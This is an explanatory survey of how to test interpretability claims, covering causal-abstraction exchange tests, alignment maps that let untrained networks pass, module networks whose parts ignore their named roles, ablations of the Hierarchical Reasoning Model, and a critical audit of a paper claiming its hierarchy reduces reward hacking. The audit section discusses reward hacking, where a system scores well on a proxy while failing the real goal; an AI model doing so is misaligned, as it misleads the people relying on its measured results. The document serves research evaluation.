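*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly on all four combinations. The causal model proposed for it has two inner variables, and each can be exchanged across 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for 32 exchanges in total. The network's output differs from the causal model's on six of these, so its accuracy on the exchanges is 26/32 = 81.25%. The network's correct answers therefore don't guarantee that it has the proposed inner structure. Training on the exchanges raises the score to 100% without changing the network's answers.

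The score needs a baseline because a module that the network ignores will still score 60% if 60 of 100 exchanges should leave the answer unchanged. It is better to report a separate score for the exchanges that should change the answer.

A high score can also be consistent with more than one explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes tests on GPT-2 small, a language model trained here to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, exchanges supported the hypothesis that the model still held the numbers separately. But the hypothesis that a layer already held the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer. This is probably because copying all three separate numbers from the source also produces the source's sum, so this exchange can't show whether the model has added them yet.

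Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to the harder problem of deciding whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "not" and "some". A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, was right 88% of the time, and exchanges showed that it partly followed the causal model's tree of steps. A simpler network that was right 46% of the time showed no such structure.

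### Maps that let almost any network pass

In a large network, a variable such as a + b may be spread over many neurons that also do other jobs. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They exchange some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

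Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test becomes empty. If a network solves a task, some map will make it pass as an implementation of any algorithm that solves the same task. The same adding network would pass as one that computes a + b first and as one that computes b + c first. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
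- every input leaves a different pattern of activations in every layer;
- every output is reachable from some pattern in every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

This works because each input produces its own pattern of activations. A flexible enough map can in effect identify the exact inputs from these patterns, compute the algorithm's answer after the exchange, and set activations that make the network give that answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

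The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi have found a mango and should complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on exchanges. The two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, could also be matched to the algorithm. On another task, about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a small untrained network scored over 80%.

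Two results suggest ways to improve the test. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low, so testing on new content can expose a map that only memorises. Linear maps also tracked the model's real ability much more closely as the model trained, although they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

Restricting the map to linear functions is reasonable for now. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks do, so a failed linear test doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

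Modular systems offer a better solution, which is one of the strongest arguments for building them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a causal model and a network can agree under every matching intervention, yet this agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. In a modular system, a builder who claims that module A holds a + b has already specified the location. The tester can exchange A's whole output without training a map to find the variable, so there is no map that could compute a + b in A's place. This test requires that A's output contain the variable and little else, and that the information have no other route to module B.

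### Modules that did not do what their names said

Neural module networks seem ideal for this kind of test. They turn a question into a short program and run it with modules named for their functions. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The *find* module should mark every dog in the picture, *filter* should keep the black ones, and *count* should count what it receives. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal.

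In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether each module did its intended job. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects each module should have marked. The researchers scored how well the modules' choices matched these boxes with F1, where 1 is perfect. The best possible average was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among boxes from an object detector. The researchers gave every network the correct program, so any failure came from the modules.

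| Version of the network | Correct answers | Match with intended outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *Count* also receives visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with *find* and *filter* trained first on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module denied the words it doesn't need | 68.7% | 0.47 |

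The most accurate version was the least faithful to its program. Its *count* module received visual features, so it could do the work of *find* and *filter* itself, and training on final answers did not penalize this. In one case, *count* correctly returned three even though *find* had produced meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes.

The last row deals with a less obvious leak. In "red car", a transformer's vector for "car" can already contain "red". The *find* module may then look only for red cars, leaving *filter* nothing to do. Hiding the other words prevents this. The improved network was still far below the ceiling, and its performance varied by object. *Find* scored an average of 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so someone who checked only common objects would trust the module too much.

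Experiments on questions about text show that modules can compensate for each other. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a network without modules for sorting and comparing, *find[touchdown]* had to pick out the longest touchdown instead of all of them. The network's score fell only from 65.7 to 63.8, but the error in its modules' outputs rose from 6.5 to 8.4. Someone who removes a module and retrains the system may therefore wrongly conclude that the module hardly mattered, when other modules have learned to do its job. In another comparison, adding a module that could answer directly from the text raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 and the module error from 6.9 to 9.5. The added module improved performance by bypassing the readable parts, like a side channel in a concept bottleneck model.

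More faithful modules sometimes handled new kinds of question better. In one text experiment, the researchers trained on "maximum" and "greater than" and tested on "minimum" and "less than". Training the modules on their intended outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On pictures, though, the least faithful network tended to generalise best, so good generalisation isn't reliable evidence that modules do their named jobs.

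*Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that walks through simulated houses to answer questions. For a question about a piano, its top level issues named orders such as *exit-room*, *find-room[living]* and *find-object[piano]*. The paper presents these names as an advantage for interpretability because an observer can see what the agent is trying to do. However, what the lower level does may not match the order. A tester could replace "piano" with "chair" in the order while both objects are visible and see whether the agent changes direction.

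### Two levels without fixed roles

The name of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) can mislead readers about its architecture. HRM is a 27-million-parameter network for solving grid puzzles. Its low-level module updates its state several times, then its high-level module updates once. People often describe the two as a fast worker and a slow planner. An outer loop runs the whole process up to 16 times, improving the previous result.

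*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) offers some evidence that the levels differ. In the trained model, the high-level state used more dimensions as the number of tasks grew. In an untrained copy, the two levels were nearly identical on this measure, at 40.75 and 42.09. This control shows that training created the difference, but it doesn't show that the high level does any planning or that the model needs two levels.

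ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported the missing comparison between HRM's two modules and an ordinary transformer in August 2025. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a coloured grid. HRM had a published score of 41% on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on hidden ones. Its researchers then replaced the two modules with a transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, which used more computation. The outer loop, which refines the answer over repeated passes, affected the score much more than the two modules did. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

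ARC Prize also found that HRM scored 31% on the public puzzles after training only on examples from the tasks in the test, without the other 560 tasks. Most of its performance therefore came from learning those particular tasks. When HRM answers, it identifies the task by an ID number and does not read the task's examples. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM, a successor to HRM, scored zero when researchers replaced the ID with a blank or random one.

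In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the low-level one from four layers to eight. The resulting model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This kind of comparison shows that other designs can perform as well without the hierarchy, but finding out what the two levels do in a model that has them requires interventions on that model.

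Rodrigues and Kang (2026) carried out these tests in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state early on lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. When they inserted the high-level state from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle. The high-level state therefore seems to hold the developing solution.

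On mazes, the two kinds of test pointed to different levels. The table gives the change in the share of valid paths, in percentage points:

| Intervention on mazes | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Replaced with the state from another maze, from step 4 onward | Little effect until the last step (−26) | −43 to −56 |

The final answer comes from the high-level state, so removing it does serious damage. But the exchange suggests that the low-level state carries the path while the model is working. A researcher who had tried only removal would have wrongly concluded that the high-level state mainly carries the path. The labels "planner" and "worker" also give no reason to expect the levels to change roles between puzzles.

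On Sudoku, zeroing the high-level state at only the last step lowered the score by 26.0 points, more than the 19.3 points lost when it was zeroed at all 16 steps. Perhaps the low-level state partly compensates when the high-level state is missing from the start. Whatever the reason, the drop can't be a simple measure of how much information the state held.

Probes gave even weaker evidence that the model uses the information they detect. They identified violations of Sudoku's rules in both states with about 88% accuracy, but removing the directions they used had no more effect than removing random ones. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features, Sudoku accuracy fell by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 points when they removed 50 at random. They conclude that the computation is spread widely over the state.

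However, the damage may come from the way the researchers removed the features, which was to replace the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. This seems likely because the losses were almost identical, at 29.64 and 29.63 points, in a version of HRM trained with full gradients. The right control would be to use the reconstruction with no features removed.

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution. However, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) had found that on individual Sudokus, the error usually stays flat for many steps and then drops suddenly to zero, or never does. Averaging across puzzles hides this pattern. If ten puzzles each jump from wrong to right at a different step, average accuracy rises smoothly by a tenth at a time, although no puzzle improved gradually. The results from individual puzzles are more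 informative here, and they suggest a process closer to repeated guessing.

Ren and Liu also tested HRM on inputs unlike its training data. The model solved 55% of extremely hard Sudokus, yet it sometimes failed when only one cell was blank. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer stable only about 75% of the time. Its training data contained only very hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding easier versions to the training data removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%. The explanation "HRM applies the rules of Sudoku" would therefore have passed many tests on hard puzzles but failed on a puzzle with one blank cell.

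### Auditing *The Horcrux*

*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) proposes a hierarchy designed to expose reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure of success while failing at the real goal. A planner divides the task, a coordinator routes the parts, and four executors carry them out. All are GPT-2-style transformers. The paper includes diagrams meant to show where reward hacking arises. Its main claim is that dividing tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduces reward hacking by 34% across four kinds of failure.

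The 1,000 samples mentioned in the abstract were used for training. The test used 50, with somewhere between zero and 25 in each category. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the 34%, so readers can't recompute it. If hacking fell from 12 cases to 8 in a category with 25 samples at each depth, that would be a 33% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 43 percentage points to a rise of 11. The researchers answered "There is no need" to a conference checklist's question about statistical significance.

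The range of 12 to 25 steps is also puzzling, because the published configuration lists divisions into 2, 4, 8 and 16. If those were the depths tested, only 16 falls within the range, and the data could not show that its limits are 12 and 25. The title also refers to embodied AI systems, but the data consist of human preferences between chatbot replies.

The correlation between the proxy reward, which the system could exploit, and the true reward was −0.283, so replies that scored higher on the proxy tended to score slightly lower on the true reward. Reward hacking would tend to produce this pattern, so the result doesn't support the claim that the design prevents it. The evidence is weak either way, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.52 to just below zero if the figure covers all 50 samples, and there is no equivalent figure for a flat model to compare it with.

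The diagrams have a more basic problem, which a reader can find from the formulas without running any code. The "attention waterfall" is supposed to show how attention flows between tokens. Whenever an attention weight at position t exceeds 0.5, the drawing rule adds an arrow

t → t + 8

Every arrow therefore spans eight positions. If a strong weight links position 20 to position 21 in one text and to position 60 in another, the diagram shows an arrow from 20 to 28 both times. The model affects where the arrows start, but not their direction or length.

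The "reward flow topography" is a landscape over layers and time, with peaks where the system may be exploiting its reward. Its height at time t is the gap between the two rewards, and the formula for layer ℓ is

S(t, ℓ) = S(t)

The map copies the same value to every layer. If the gap at step 5 is 0.05, the map shows 0.05 at every layer from 1 to 12, so it can't locate anything in the network. The map's risk score is one minus the executors' consistency. The paper reports a consistency of 0.164 with no variation, so the risk is 0.836 everywhere.

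To their credit, Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge many of the study's limits, including the small sample, the single model family, detection thresholds that may overfit, and a link between depth and hacking that is only a correlation. They add that limited capacity, rather than interpretability, could explain the pattern. They call the work a position paper, and they had planned but not yet run tests that remove the planner, coordinator and executors. These admissions contradict the abstract's confident claim of a 34% reduction. The architecture might still be useful, but the published evidence doesn't show that it reduces reward hacking or that its diagrams reveal the cause.

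### A checklist for transparency claims

1. **Prediction.** Did the researchers write down what the explanation predicts before running the test? Would a rival explanation have predicted the same thing?

2. **Numbers.** How many test cases were there in each category, and how large is the margin of error? Can a reader recompute the headline figure?

3. **Removal.** What replaced the missing output, and had the rest of the system ever received such a value? Did the researchers also remove modules together, in case one compensates for another?

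4. **Exchange.** How many of the exchanges should have changed the answer, and in how many of those did it change as predicted?

5. **Fitted maps.** If the researchers trained a map to find a variable, does it work on new content, and does it fail on an untrained network?

6. **Other routes.** Can information reach the output without passing through the named module?

7. **Controls.** Does a random group of the same size, or a flat system with equal parameters and computation, give the same result?

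8. **Unusual inputs.** Did the tests include rare objects, very easy cases and tasks on which the modules might change roles?

9. **Diagrams.** Which features of the picture come from the model, and which come from the drawing rule? Feed in an untrained model or shuffled data. If the picture looks much the same, it isn't evidence about the trained model.
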